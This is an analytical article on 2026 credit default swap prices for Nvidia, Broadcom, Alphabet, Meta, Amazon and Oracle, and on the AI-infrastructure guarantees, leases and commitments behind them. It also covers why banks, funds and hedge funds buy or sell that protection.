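SB Energy told prospective shareholders that its ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia's guarantee. But the guarantee may not protect everyone who lends against the buildings. Perera found that a landlord can sell a building with its lease and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. In his example, a bank that lent the buyer $80 million then recovers $75 million instead of the full amount, while Nvidia pays $10 million either way.

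The dates also affect the price of default insurance. Swaps bought in October expire in December 2031, so even the first Ohio guarantee will overlap with them for less than four years. OpenAI expects construction at the campus to continue until 2032, so some buildings may open after the swaps expire.

### Smaller promises that could cost money sooner

By 25 October Nvidia's guarantees had a combined limit of $118 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Nvidia had also agreed to rent up to $32 billion of computing capacity from neoclouds.

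| Commitment at 25 October 2026 | Maximum | When Nvidia would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantees | $105 billion | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer doesn't cover the loss |
| Support for power and computer systems | $9.5 billion | A customer fails to meet its obligations |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | A neocloud stops paying its rent |
| Agreements to rent neoclouds' capacity | $32 billion | Other customers don't take the capacity |

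The rental agreements resemble Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia commits to rent them, typically for six years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia then gets a share of the rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* assigned $6 billion of July's $36 billion total to the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, before any Ohio guarantee starts.

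Under these agreements, Nvidia would have to pay for unused capacity if customers rented less, even if nobody defaulted. A fall in demand in 2027 could therefore cost Nvidia money through the $32 billion of rental agreements without costing it anything on the $105 billion in Ohio.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and at the time also its interim chief executive, said in November that the rental agreements apply only if the neocloud raises its own financing and the chips are installed and working. If a project misses its deadlines, Nvidia can reduce or withdraw its commitment. "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore," she said of such cases. These terms protect Nvidia from late construction, as Observer explained, but they don't protect it if a data centre opens on time and has too few customers.

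Kress also said Nvidia would choose more carefully whom to support and give priority to its own suppliers. Jensen Huang, who had built up the financing business, returned as chief executive six days later. The contract terms Kress described still apply, but Nvidia may become less cautious about new deals.

### Talks compared with signed deals

Nvidia's spread jumped in July because of deals that it mostly had not signed. The deals were worth more than $750 billion, according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). That total included a new partnership with the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, which Nvidia valued at over $500 billion. Most of the rest was the proposed $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, which was to cover all 10 gigawatts of the Ohio campus.

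Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that the guarantee Nvidia signed three weeks later was $145 billion smaller. Nvidia kept an option to support about 3.8 more gigawatts at its sole discretion. It had also discussed helping OpenAI finance $350 billion of chip purchases, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. Nvidia's October guarantees were far smaller than that.

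In August Nvidia also announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Outside investors would supply the money and Nvidia would guarantee part of it. Nvidia said the plan would develop "over time" and was "subject to definitive agreements". At the end of October Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio totaled $13 billion, so it had made binding guarantees for very little of the plan, if any.

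The signed promises are therefore much smaller than the headline figures. But default swaps last five years, and a buyer in July had reason to care about guarantees Nvidia might give in 2027 or 2028. The spread also kept rising after the Ohio guarantee turned out to be less than half the expected size, which makes it hard to blame that one deal for the October record.

### The charge of circular financing

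Nvidia's critics call this circular financing because Nvidia supports customers who then buy its chips, which they say makes demand look stronger than it is. Protos reported that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against companies' shares, blamed circular spending when Nvidia's spread jumped in July. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said that more and more capital was going toward financing future AI customers. If those customers could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's help, its sales would fall once it stopped helping.

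Huang called the charge "ridiculous" in January while defending an investment in CoreWeave. He argued that Nvidia's money was a small part of what CoreWeave would eventually have to raise. Kress responded in August, "We're not making loans," and added that independent investors assess each deal, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that she also said Nvidia's risk was limited because its equipment is "fungible", meaning that another customer can use it if the original one changes its plans.

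Nvidia's accounts support Huang's claim that the company's own money explains only a small part of demand. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, when its revenue was $177.8 billion. Even if all of that money had returned as chip orders, it would have made up less than a quarter of sales. In the following quarter, 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, and it expects its large cloud customers to arrange their own sites. However, some of those customers buy chips to serve AI developers that have yet to make a profit. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is the largest example.

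The guarantees are harder to defend on these grounds. Kress is right that a guarantee is not a loan, since Nvidia pays only if the customer fails, but Nvidia still takes on much of the risk that a lender would otherwise bear. Her point about independent investors is weaker still, because an investor with a guarantee from Nvidia has less reason to worry about whether OpenAI can pay. SB Energy's warning to its shareholders suggests that the Ohio campus would have trouble getting the same financing without Nvidia.

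Nvidia also gives some customers ordinary trade credit. In the July quarter, customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, because Nvidia had agreed to longer payment terms with some companies that have investment-grade credit ratings. Customers owed Nvidia $81 billion by late October, about $18 billion more than three months earlier. Perera points out that the increase is not evidence of late payment.

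How easily Nvidia could find new users for its equipment depends on whether one customer fails or many cut back together. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress as saying that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate in November. In that market, if only OpenAI failed, Nvidia could probably find other companies to take the computing power and buildings. But Kress expected AI developers to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the coming year. If they all cut back together, Nvidia would have to find replacements while rents were falling.

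### Weighing the promises against Nvidia's cash flow

Nvidia's free cash flow was $43.8 billion in the October quarter, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Nvidia (Q3 Results)*. Free cash flow for the first nine months of its fiscal year was about $114 billion, nearly as much as the limit on all its guarantees. The Ohio limit averages $11.7 billion for each of the nine buildings, which Nvidia generates in less than four weeks at the October quarter's rate.

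Nvidia could make money from the Ohio deal even if OpenAI failed. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment at the campus would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 72%, its profit before overheads and tax would be $108 billion to $144 billion, more than the most it could owe under the guarantees. Nvidia would earn this only if OpenAI or its lenders paid for the chips. If Nvidia also guaranteed the loans for the chips, as it discussed in July, a default could cost it a large part of that profit.

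Nvidia returned nearly $26 billion to shareholders in the July quarter, more than its free cash flow of $21.3 billion, and another $28.1 billion in the October quarter. Its board has authorised a further $227 billion of share buybacks, which it expects to complete by the end of 2027. If business weakens, Nvidia can stop buying back shares to save cash, but it must still honour any guarantees it has given.

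Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are probably a greater risk to bondholders than its guarantees. By late October it had agreed to buy $390 billion of memory, other components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion in April. It expects to take $203 billion of this in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Nvidia forecasts that revenue will grow by about 75% that year, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Production would then cost about $200 billion, so Nvidia has already ordered nearly everything it would need to meet that forecast.

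If annual revenue instead fell to $232 billion, half the October quarter's annualized rate, Nvidia would need only $58 billion of supplies at a margin of about 75%. It would have ordered about $145 billion more than that. The excess would be larger than all its guarantees together and would use up its pre-tax earnings of roughly $130 billion. Nvidia could probably delay or resell some of the orders, and it had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities in July. A default would still be unlikely, and the guarantees, which would not yet have begun in Ohio, would be a smaller problem than the excess orders.

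### Nvidia's spread and the trouble on its board

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's spread in basis points | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 40 | Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds |
| 27 July | 82 | Reports of the $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI |
| 29 July | 83.7 | The July peak |
| 10 August | 79.8 | News of the $500 billion financing plan |
| About 19 October | 101 | The October sell-off in technology shares and bonds |
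| 25 November | 147 | Renewed fears about AI debt and a review of Nvidia's rating |

Scenari Economici's *Nvidia resta "AA", ma i mercati non ci credono più* (2026) gives most of these figures. The last figure, an intraday record of 147.27 in ICE's data, followed two weeks of confusion over who would run Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it did so on 23 November.

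Two days later S&P said it might cut Nvidia's credit rating from AA, its third-highest grade, after a review lasting up to 90 days. It questioned whether long-serving directors were still independent, and criticised the lack of a succession plan at a company that depends heavily on one person. It also cited possible violations of export controls on chips. S&P said it was "unaware of any remedial action enacted by the board", in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *AA, For Now* (2026).

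S&P expects to cut the rating by no more than one notch, unless it finds that the events have damaged Nvidia's reputation or future business. A one-notch cut would leave Nvidia at AA-, six notches above Oracle's BBB-. Moody's had already lowered its outlook on Nvidia from positive to stable the week after Huang resigned, but kept its rating at Aa1, its second-highest grade, Barbuscia reported in *S&P mulls cutting Nvidia's rating by a notch over governance concerns*.

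The October record came weeks before the trouble on the board, so that trouble can't explain it. By the time of the record, Nvidia's spread had risen about 61 basis points of an eventual 107. Governance can account for at most the remaining 46, and probably accounts for much less. The spread rose by at most 6 points on the day of S&P's announcement, when CoreWeave's and SoftBank's spreads also jumped. Nvidia's shares had gained 31% on the day Huang returned, so if his absence had been the main worry, the cost of insuring the debt should have fallen that week.

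The price also seems far too high for Nvidia's credit rating. In early November, S&P's market data showed the swaps trading at levels typical of companies rated BB, which is junk. Assuming a 40% recovery rate, a spread of 147 basis points implies about a 12% chance of default within five years, compared with 3% at the June price. Moody's, by contrast, expects Nvidia to have more than $240 billion of cash by 2028.

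Default swaps on chip makers can be expensive even if no one expects a default, according to Goldman Sachs' credit strategists. Chip makers have sold relatively few bonds, but they are guaranteeing a growing amount of other companies' debt. Investors who want to reduce their exposure to those guarantees have little choice but to buy swaps on the guarantor. As a result, Scenari Economici reported, swaps on chip makers cost 75 basis points more than the level implied by their bonds, compared with 45 for hyperscalers.

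Goldman Sachs expects AI projects to need $545 billion of financing in 2027, including $320 billion for chips and computing power, nearly seven times the current pace. Much of that financing would rely on chip makers' guarantees. A cut in Nvidia's rating would therefore matter more for the loans that are cheaper because Nvidia backs them than for Nvidia's own modest debt.

### Broadcom's package for Anthropic

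Broadcom's exposure comes mainly from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Late on 26 October, Broadcom and a group of lenders announced $63 billion of financing to supply Anthropic with Broadcom chips and networking equipment. A new company will borrow the money, buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The new company can repay its lenders if Anthropic pays its rent.

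Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone is committing money that ranks behind that debt. The package could include a bond sale of up to about $21 billion, perhaps in early 2027, Business Standard reported.

Broadcom is giving the senior lenders "residual value support", which protects them if the chips are worth less than expected. It provided a similar guarantee of up to $29 billion for an earlier $35 billion deal, in which Apollo and Blackstone financed chips for Anthropic. If the new support covered all the senior debt, Broadcom could owe up to $72.5 billion across the two deals, though Anthropic's payments and the value of the chips should reduce any loss.

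Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the October deal "validates that there is capital available" for the growth in AI computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. But he had spent nearly two months persuading banks to take part, and some grew more uneasy in the final weeks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account in ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*. He reached an agreement with the banks' leaders over the last weekend. The banks obtained higher interest rates and further assurances about Broadcom's guarantee in case Anthropic failed to repay, so Broadcom accepted more of the risk.

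Broadcom's record spread on 29 October came after Alphabet's results, but Broadcom's promises may help explain why its debt cost so much more to insure than Nvidia's. Its guarantees depend on the value of chips, which age much faster than the buildings Nvidia is supporting in Ohio. If Anthropic stops paying, the custom chips may also suit fewer other customers. The new deliveries also begin about a year before the first Ohio guarantee.

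Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it took on several such deals in a short time. Broadcom has already done two for the same customer.

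## Alphabet, Meta and Amazon: record prices at companies with strong credit

CNA reported that insuring Meta's debt cost about 104 basis points a year in mid-October 2026, compared with about 60 for an index of investment-grade companies. Insuring Meta's debt therefore cost over 70% more, even though S&P rates the company AA-, its fourth-highest grade, and most companies in such an index have lower ratings.

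In November 2025, protection on Alphabet and Amazon cost about 38 basis points, and the big technology companies were cheaper to insure than many investment-grade borrowers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網 (2025). Alphabet's price reached 67 in July 2026 and about 84 on 29 October. Meta's price set another record on 22 October, at 114.79 in Markit's data, according to CNA's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*. ICE's figure that day was about 119, according to ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report.

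The record for Amazon is less certain. KSL listed it among the companies at record highs on 15 October, but a week later CNA, citing S&P data, described the cost of insuring Amazon's debt as close to its highest since March 2020. This suggests the cost was higher during the pandemic sell-off.

### The three companies' accounts

| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capital expenditure in 2026 | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $135–145 billion |
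| Operating cash flow | about $180 billion (12 months to September) | $168.3 billion (12 months to September) | $115.8 billion (2025) |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion (third quarter) | −$42.4 billion (12 months to September) | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) |
| Debt | at most about $240 billion | at most about $210 billion | $80.9 billion |
| S&P rating | AA+ (late 2025) | AA (late 2025) | AA-, negative outlook |
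| Spread in late October | about 84 | near its highest since March 2020 | 115 to 119 |

The debt figures for Alphabet and Amazon are upper bounds. Protos reported in July that Moody's put the combined direct debt of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave at roughly $460 billion. Subtracting what Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave owed around the middle of the year leaves about $210 billion for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together. Alphabet's bound is higher because it sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. Both bounds are probably far too high, because each assumes that the other two companies owed nothing, though they would rise somewhat if Moody's was using older accounts.

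Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier to $51.4 billion in the third quarter, while its operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow was negative again, after Alphabet reported in July its first deficit since its 2004 listing.

Timing contributed a lot to the third-quarter deficit. Tax payments, unpaid customer bills, growing inventory and similar items used up $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, Alphabet would have had free cash flow of about $8 billion. But to meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than its operations would have produced in the third quarter even without those items. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according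 to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

Alphabet published these results on 28 October. The next day its spread rose by about 5 basis points to 84, the largest increase since July, Business Standard reported. Revenue had grown 25%, but both revenue and advertising sales fell short of analysts' expectations. Lenders care about advertising because it brings in most of the cash that would repay them.

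Amazon has the largest deficit of the three. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, after raising the plan in July from $200 billion. Yet Amazon (2026) also reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, and 39% growth in sales at its cloud division, AWS.

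### Meta's October

On 21 October Meta (2026) raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion. The next day its spread was on track for its biggest one-day rise since at least 2025. News reports linked the rise to the new forecast, but its midpoint had risen by only $2.5 billion, or less than 2%.

Lenders had other reasons to worry that day. Meta reported free cash flow of −$2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since 2012. Its commitments to future leases and purchases had grown from almost $700 billion in July to about $825 billion. The same day, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a privacy case (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). The penalty accrues 15% interest, or about $3.75 billion a year, while the judgment stands. In August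 Meta had agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle claims about teenagers' mental health. The penalty and the settlement together equal more than half of Meta's long-term debt, though Meta intends to appeal against the penalty and can pay most of the settlement over ten years.

Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI. Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at Interactive Brokers, said investors saw them as a back door to issuing more stock, which added to the fall in Meta's share price. The new shares should be good news for lenders, because Meta never has to repay money it raises from shareholders. The rise in Meta's spread suggests that lenders gave more weight to its planned spending.

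On 30 October S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating to negative, which means it could cut the rating within about two years. S&P said Meta had fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI and that nobody knew how long its free cash flow would stay negative, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s rating outlook cut to negative by S&P on AI spending* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet already earn money by renting much of their computing power to other companies. Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own products and is still planning its cloud business. This probably helps explain why Meta's debt costs more to insure than Alphabet's, even though Alphabet's quarterly deficit was four times larger.

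S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, with cash deficits of $39 billion and $71 billion in those years, according to *S&P Global cuts Meta’s outlook to 'negative' over high AI spending* (Kitson, 2026). Meta's debt could exceed one year's earnings in 2027, up from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025. Meta replied that it "respectfully" disagreed with S&P about its ability to make money from AI. It says its AI investments are already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue. Its total revenue grew 26% in the third quarter.

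### Why Meta costs more than the index

Expected bond sales partly explain the record prices. As with Oracle before its November sale, investors who expect many new bonds also expect the ones they own to lose value, which gives them a reason to buy protection in advance. Mark Clegg, a senior fixed-income trader at Allspring Global Investments, said every huge spending figure led investors to work out how much debt might follow. He said the AI race was turning into a race for financing.

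The October price moves fit this explanation. Meta's and Alphabet's spreads jumped after the companies published their spending and cash flow, though nobody was suggesting that either was about to miss a payment. Alphabet also raised $41.1 billion from notes and shares in a quarter when its deficit was $9.1 billion, so it is already raising money for later spending. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, expected more bond sales and attributed part of the rise in spreads to them and the rest to weaker finances.

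George Catrambone, head of fixed income for the Americas at the asset manager DWS, said in July that investors were using default swaps to protect themselves against rating cuts and market swings, according to 龙. He had seen more of this hedging after companies published their spending plans. S&P's decision on Meta shows that the concern about rating cuts was reasonable.

But downgrades can't explain the whole gap. A one-notch cut by S&P would leave Meta rated A+, still higher than most companies in the index. Unlike Oracle, Meta is also far from a rating at which funds would have to sell its bonds. Even an investor certain of the downgrade would have no obvious reason to pay more for protection on Meta than on a typical BBB company.

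Lenders' concentrated exposure better explains a price above the index. Barclays measured this exposure with "duration times spread", where duration is roughly the percentage a bond loses when its yield rises by one point, and spread is its extra yield over US Treasuries. A bond with a duration of 10 and a spread of 1.2 points scores 12, and would lose about 1.2% of its value if all spreads widened by a tenth. The six largest technology companies accounted for 8.6% of this risk among US high-grade corporate bonds, Protos reported.

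A fund manager who holds a lot of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon bonds may consider each company safe but still worry about losing money on all three at once. When risk is this concentrated, investors will obviously want to buy default swaps, Jim Caron of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said, according to World Journal. Few investors are as exposed to a railway or a food company, so there is less demand to insure the debt of a typical company in the index.

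Goldman Sachs estimates that swaps on hyperscalers cost an average of 45 basis points more than their bonds imply, which gives a rough idea of how much hedging demand adds to the price. Meta's swaps cost almost exactly that much more than the index in mid-October. If the average applied to Meta, its bonds would have implied a price of about 59 basis points, and hedging demand could account for the entire gap with the index. But 59 is still high for an AA- company, so bond investors also seem to consider Meta riskier than its rating suggests.

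### Leases and separate financing companies

Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability when the lease starts, which can be years after the company signs it. Suppose Meta agrees in 2026 to rent a data centre for 20 years from 2029, at $1 billion a year. It has promised to pay $20 billion, but its balance sheet shows no liability for the lease until 2029, when it records the present value of the rent, about $11.5 billion at a 6% discount rate.

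Meta's March 2026 filing, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), put its leases of this kind at $182.9 billion, mostly for data centres. By the end of September they had roughly doubled to about $370 billion, judging by Meta's $825 billion in total commitments minus $454.5 billion in purchases and other contracts. The six companies that Moody's examined had $1.2 trillion in lease commitments for land, offices and data centres, more than two and a half times their direct debt.

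BTW Media warns against adding capital expenditure, lease commitments and debt together, because they measure different things. The lease figures are also undiscounted, so in the example above they would include the full $20 billion. Moody's $1.2 trillion therefore indicates how much the companies have promised to pay landlords in the future, but it is a poor measure of what they would have to borrow to own the same buildings.

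Meta has also financed its data centres through separate companies, which sell bonds and repay them with the rent Meta pays. The debt appears in those companies' accounts, so Meta's reported debt is lower.

The largest example is Beignet Investor LLC, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025 for Meta's Hyperion data centre. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta's own bonds. They pay 6.581% and mature in 2049. In September 2026 they fell to a record low of 94.4 cents on the dollar, having traded as high as 110 soon after the sale, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (2026). Meta's shares rose by as much as 9% the same day. Unlike shareholders, the Beignet bondholders would not gain from a successful new product, because their interest rate is fixed.

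Borrowing for another Meta data centre, a $12 billion project in Texas, was more expensive still. By July the cost had reportedly risen close to that of junk debt. John Aylward, chief investment officer of Sona Asset Management, compared the debt to bonds rated B-, well below investment grade, and called the situation startling. A landlord normally recovers its financing costs through the rent, so Meta may end up paying much of the higher interest itself. Keeping debt off its balance sheet can therefore cost Meta more than selling its own bonds.

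These arrangements may also raise the price of Meta's default swaps. Beignet relies on Meta's rent to pay its bondholders, so they can hedge by buying swaps on Meta, much as banks have done with Oracle. The swaps would not pay out if Beignet alone missed a payment, but demand for them can still grow faster than the debt on Meta's balance sheet.

In July Alphabet's Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's lease payments at five data centres, which helped Anthropic obtain the equivalent of about $35 billion in loans. By the end of September, Alphabet's guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment totalled $98.5 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is close to the $118 billion limit on Nvidia's guarantees.

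### How quickly could they repay their debts?

Operating cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its staff, suppliers, taxes and interest, but before investing in new buildings and equipment. The table shows how long each company would take to repay its debts if it stopped investing and used all of that money for repayment. It gives the time for debt alone, then for debt plus leases that haven't started.

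| Company | Yearly operating cash flow | Years to repay debt | Years to repay debt and future leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $116 billion | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | at most 1.3 | at most 2.1 |
| Amazon | $168 billion | at most 1.3 | about 3.6 |

Meta's cash flow is the 2025 figure from Meta (2026). Alphabet has $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that haven't started. Amazon's entry in the last column is based on a guess that the company is responsible for a third of Moody's $1.2 trillion. That share is probably too high.

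No company could stop investing entirely, because servers wear out and some construction is already under way. If each kept spending a quarter of its 2026 plan, Meta would need about one year to repay its debt, and Alphabet and Amazon at most 1.9 years each. Including future leases would raise the figures to 5.6 years for Meta, 2.9 for Alphabet and 5.4 for Amazon. A severe advertising slump or a fall in demand for cloud computing would lengthen all of these repayment times.

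Meta held $82.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of September, slightly more than its long-term debt, so it could repay that debt without waiting for more cash to come in. On these figures, a default on its existing bonds within five years is very hard to imagine unless its business collapses or it borrows far more.

Counting leases in full makes the companies look weaker than they are, since landlords can't demand 20 years of rent at once. Vadim Solovey, head of the cloud consultancy DoiT International, said Meta was signing data-centre leases of 18 to 30 years. Over those terms, $370 billion comes to $12 billion to $21 billion a year, or 11% to 18% of Meta's 2025 operating cash flow. Meta could afford that, but it would have to keep paying even if it no longer needed the buildings. Solovey worried that Meta was signing at the top of the market, while data centres were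 scarce.

### How much of the spending is already committed?

The test depends on the companies being able to stop investing, but they have already signed contracts for much of what they plan to buy. Meta has $454.5 billion of non-cancelable commitments, most of them related to AI infrastructure. That equals almost four years of its operating cash flow. Alphabet's purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights, total $924.4 billion, or about five years of its cash flow.

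JPMorgan's forecasts put hyperscalers' capital expenditure between October 2026 and the end of 2027 at roughly $1.2 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects $685 billion of locked-in purchases to fall due by then, a little over half that amount. Some of those purchases are for electricity or rented computing power, which don't count as capital expenditure, so the companies could probably cancel or postpone about half of their planned investment, and perhaps more.

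Meta's commitments are also growing faster than it is paying them off. Including leases, they rose from about $421 billion in March to $825 billion in September, while its capital expenditure over those six months was $66 billion. If Meta wanted to be able to slow down in 2028, it would probably sign fewer contracts this long now.

### Can they slow down?

John Lloyd, global head of multi-sector and corporate credit at Janus Henderson, thinks the companies have started to respond to their lenders. He said hyperscalers had shown more discipline over capital expenditure during the October results and had raised more of their money from shareholders. Selling shares reduces the amount they need to borrow. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and bought none back. Meta can sell its new class of shares from January 2027.

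Apple shows that a large technology company can choose to spend less. It prefers renting computing power to building its own data centres, and in July it overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company while investors were worrying about AI debt. But Apple earns most of its money from devices, whereas Amazon and Alphabet sell computing power and have to build capacity before they can sell it.

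The spending plans show less evidence of discipline. In October Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast and Amazon kept its plan at $220 billion. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company expected "to continue investing aggressively". The directors who recommended Meta's new shares cited the scale of investment it needed to compete. Lloyd is right that shareholders are paying for more of the investment, but none of the three companies announced a spending cut.

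Higher borrowing costs may not deter the companies from spending. Vishwanath Tirupattur, a research director at Morgan Stanley, said even a further rise of 100 basis points wouldn't. If Meta borrowed to cover the whole $71 billion deficit that S&P forecasts for 2027, an extra percentage point of interest would cost it $710 million a year, compared with planned capital expenditure of more than $225 billion. A manager who believes that falling behind in AI could damage the whole business would readily pay that.

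Amazon and Alphabet also have customers waiting for computing power. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said customers were using new AI chips almost as fast as Amazon could install them and that he expected AWS to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the third quarter, and Alphabet's backlog reached $567.7 billion. If either company slowed down, it would lose sales to the other or fail to deliver computing power that customers had already ordered.

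Meta has fewer outside customers, so it could cut its investment with less immediate loss of revenue, and its advertising business would keep producing cash. But it also has the largest commitments relative to its cash flow, and it would have little use for much of what it has signed for if it gave up on its AI plans. It would have to rent out the spare capacity, possibly when other companies were trying to do the same.

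Lenders could be safe even if Meta doesn't slow down soon. Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025. If it borrowed enough to cover the full deficits S&P forecasts for 2026 and 2027, it would owe about $169 billion by the end of 2027, nearly three times as much but only about a year and a half of its 2025 operating cash flow.

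## Who buys and sells the protection, and how trading moves the price

Banks are among the largest buyers of default swaps on technology companies because their exposure to the sector has grown quickly, according to traders quoted in cash.ch's *KI-Boom*, a Bloomberg report from November 2025. Bond funds, share investors and hedge funds buy them too, and many of these buyers do not expect a default.

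### Why banks and funds buy

A bank that has lent to Oracle can insure the loan and keep it. Selling the loan would also remove the risk, but it might offend a customer that pays the bank to arrange bond and share sales.

Banks face a less visible risk through derivatives. Hyperscalers have sold bonds in nine currencies in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. A company that borrows in euros often signs a long-term contract with a bank to swap its euro payments for dollar payments. If exchange rates move in the bank's favour, the company owes the bank money, which the bank would lose if the company defaulted. The bank must also record a loss when the company's spread rises, because money owed by a riskier customer is worth less. Buying more protection offsets that loss, so a rise in the spread can bring in new buyers.

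Some banks may buy protection even when it is expensive, because they need it to keep lending. International rules cap a bank's exposure to one customer at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb its losses, and banks set lower limits of their own. A bank that has reached its limit for Oracle must turn down the next loan or insure some of what it has already lent. Suppose it would earn $2 million in fees on a new loan, but must insure $100 million of its existing lending for six months, until it can sell the new loan to other investors. That protection costs $750,000 at 150 basis points a year and $1.5 million at 300. The bank would still make money at 300, and would stop buying only at about 400, when the protection would cost as much as it earns in fees. The growth in banks' exposure fits this explanation, but doesn't show that any bank has reached its limit.

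Technology companies, utilities and other AI-related borrowers now make up the largest part of the investment-grade bond market, Mint reported, so a fund that follows a bond index also has to own a lot of their debt. It can keep the bonds and buy swaps on the companies it considers riskiest.

Share investors buy credit default swaps as a cheap hedge. In November 2025, a swap insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $103,000 a year. An option to sell $10 million of Oracle's shares at nearly 20% below their price at the time, valid until the end of 2026, cost $990,000. Both hedges later paid off. Oracle sold new shares at $116 in November 2026, when the $10 million holding would have been worth about $5.2 million and the option about $2.8 million. By early December, the swap had gained roughly $0.9 million, for about $110,000 in premiums.

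The swap therefore returned far more for each dollar spent, but it covered only about a fifth of the loss on the shares. The investor would have had to insure about $50 million of Oracle's debt to cover the whole loss, so share investors can create a lot of demand for swaps relative to the size of their holdings.

Hedge funds buy swaps to bet that spreads will rise, and can profit without waiting for a default. Many investors buy several companies' swaps together. In February 2026 JPMorgan introduced a basket of swaps on five of the largest hyperscalers, which trades in steps of $25 million, or $5 million for each swap, according to cash.ch's *US-Investmentbanken Goldman Sachs und JPMorgan bieten Handel mit KI-Junk-Bonds an*. An executive at a large American credit investor had already called such baskets the most common hedge, in a *Financial Times* report carried by Euro2day in December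 2025. When investors who are worried about AI in general buy the basket, they raise the price of protection on the strongest of the five companies as well as the weakest.

### Why sellers want so much

Hedge funds also sell protection. In autumn 2025 Saba Capital, the hedge fund run by Boaz Weinstein, sold swaps on Oracle, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet to banks, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Weinstein's Saba sells credit derivatives on Big Tech as AI risks grow*. Banks had never asked Saba for this kind of trade. Some large asset managers, including a private credit fund, also wanted to buy the swaps.

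Oracle's spread was then just over 105 basis points. By 19 October 2026, a seller at that price would have collected less than $100,000 on each $10 million insured, but with Oracle at 322 basis points, the contract would have shown a loss of about $0.7 million. Saba may have closed its position long before then, but a seller who had not would have needed to post collateral to cover the loss. A seller who runs out of collateral has to buy the protection back, which pushes the price up further.

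Selling swaps on five hyperscalers spreads the risk less than it seems to, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt all five. A seller who has already sold one of these swaps will therefore probably want a higher premium for the next.

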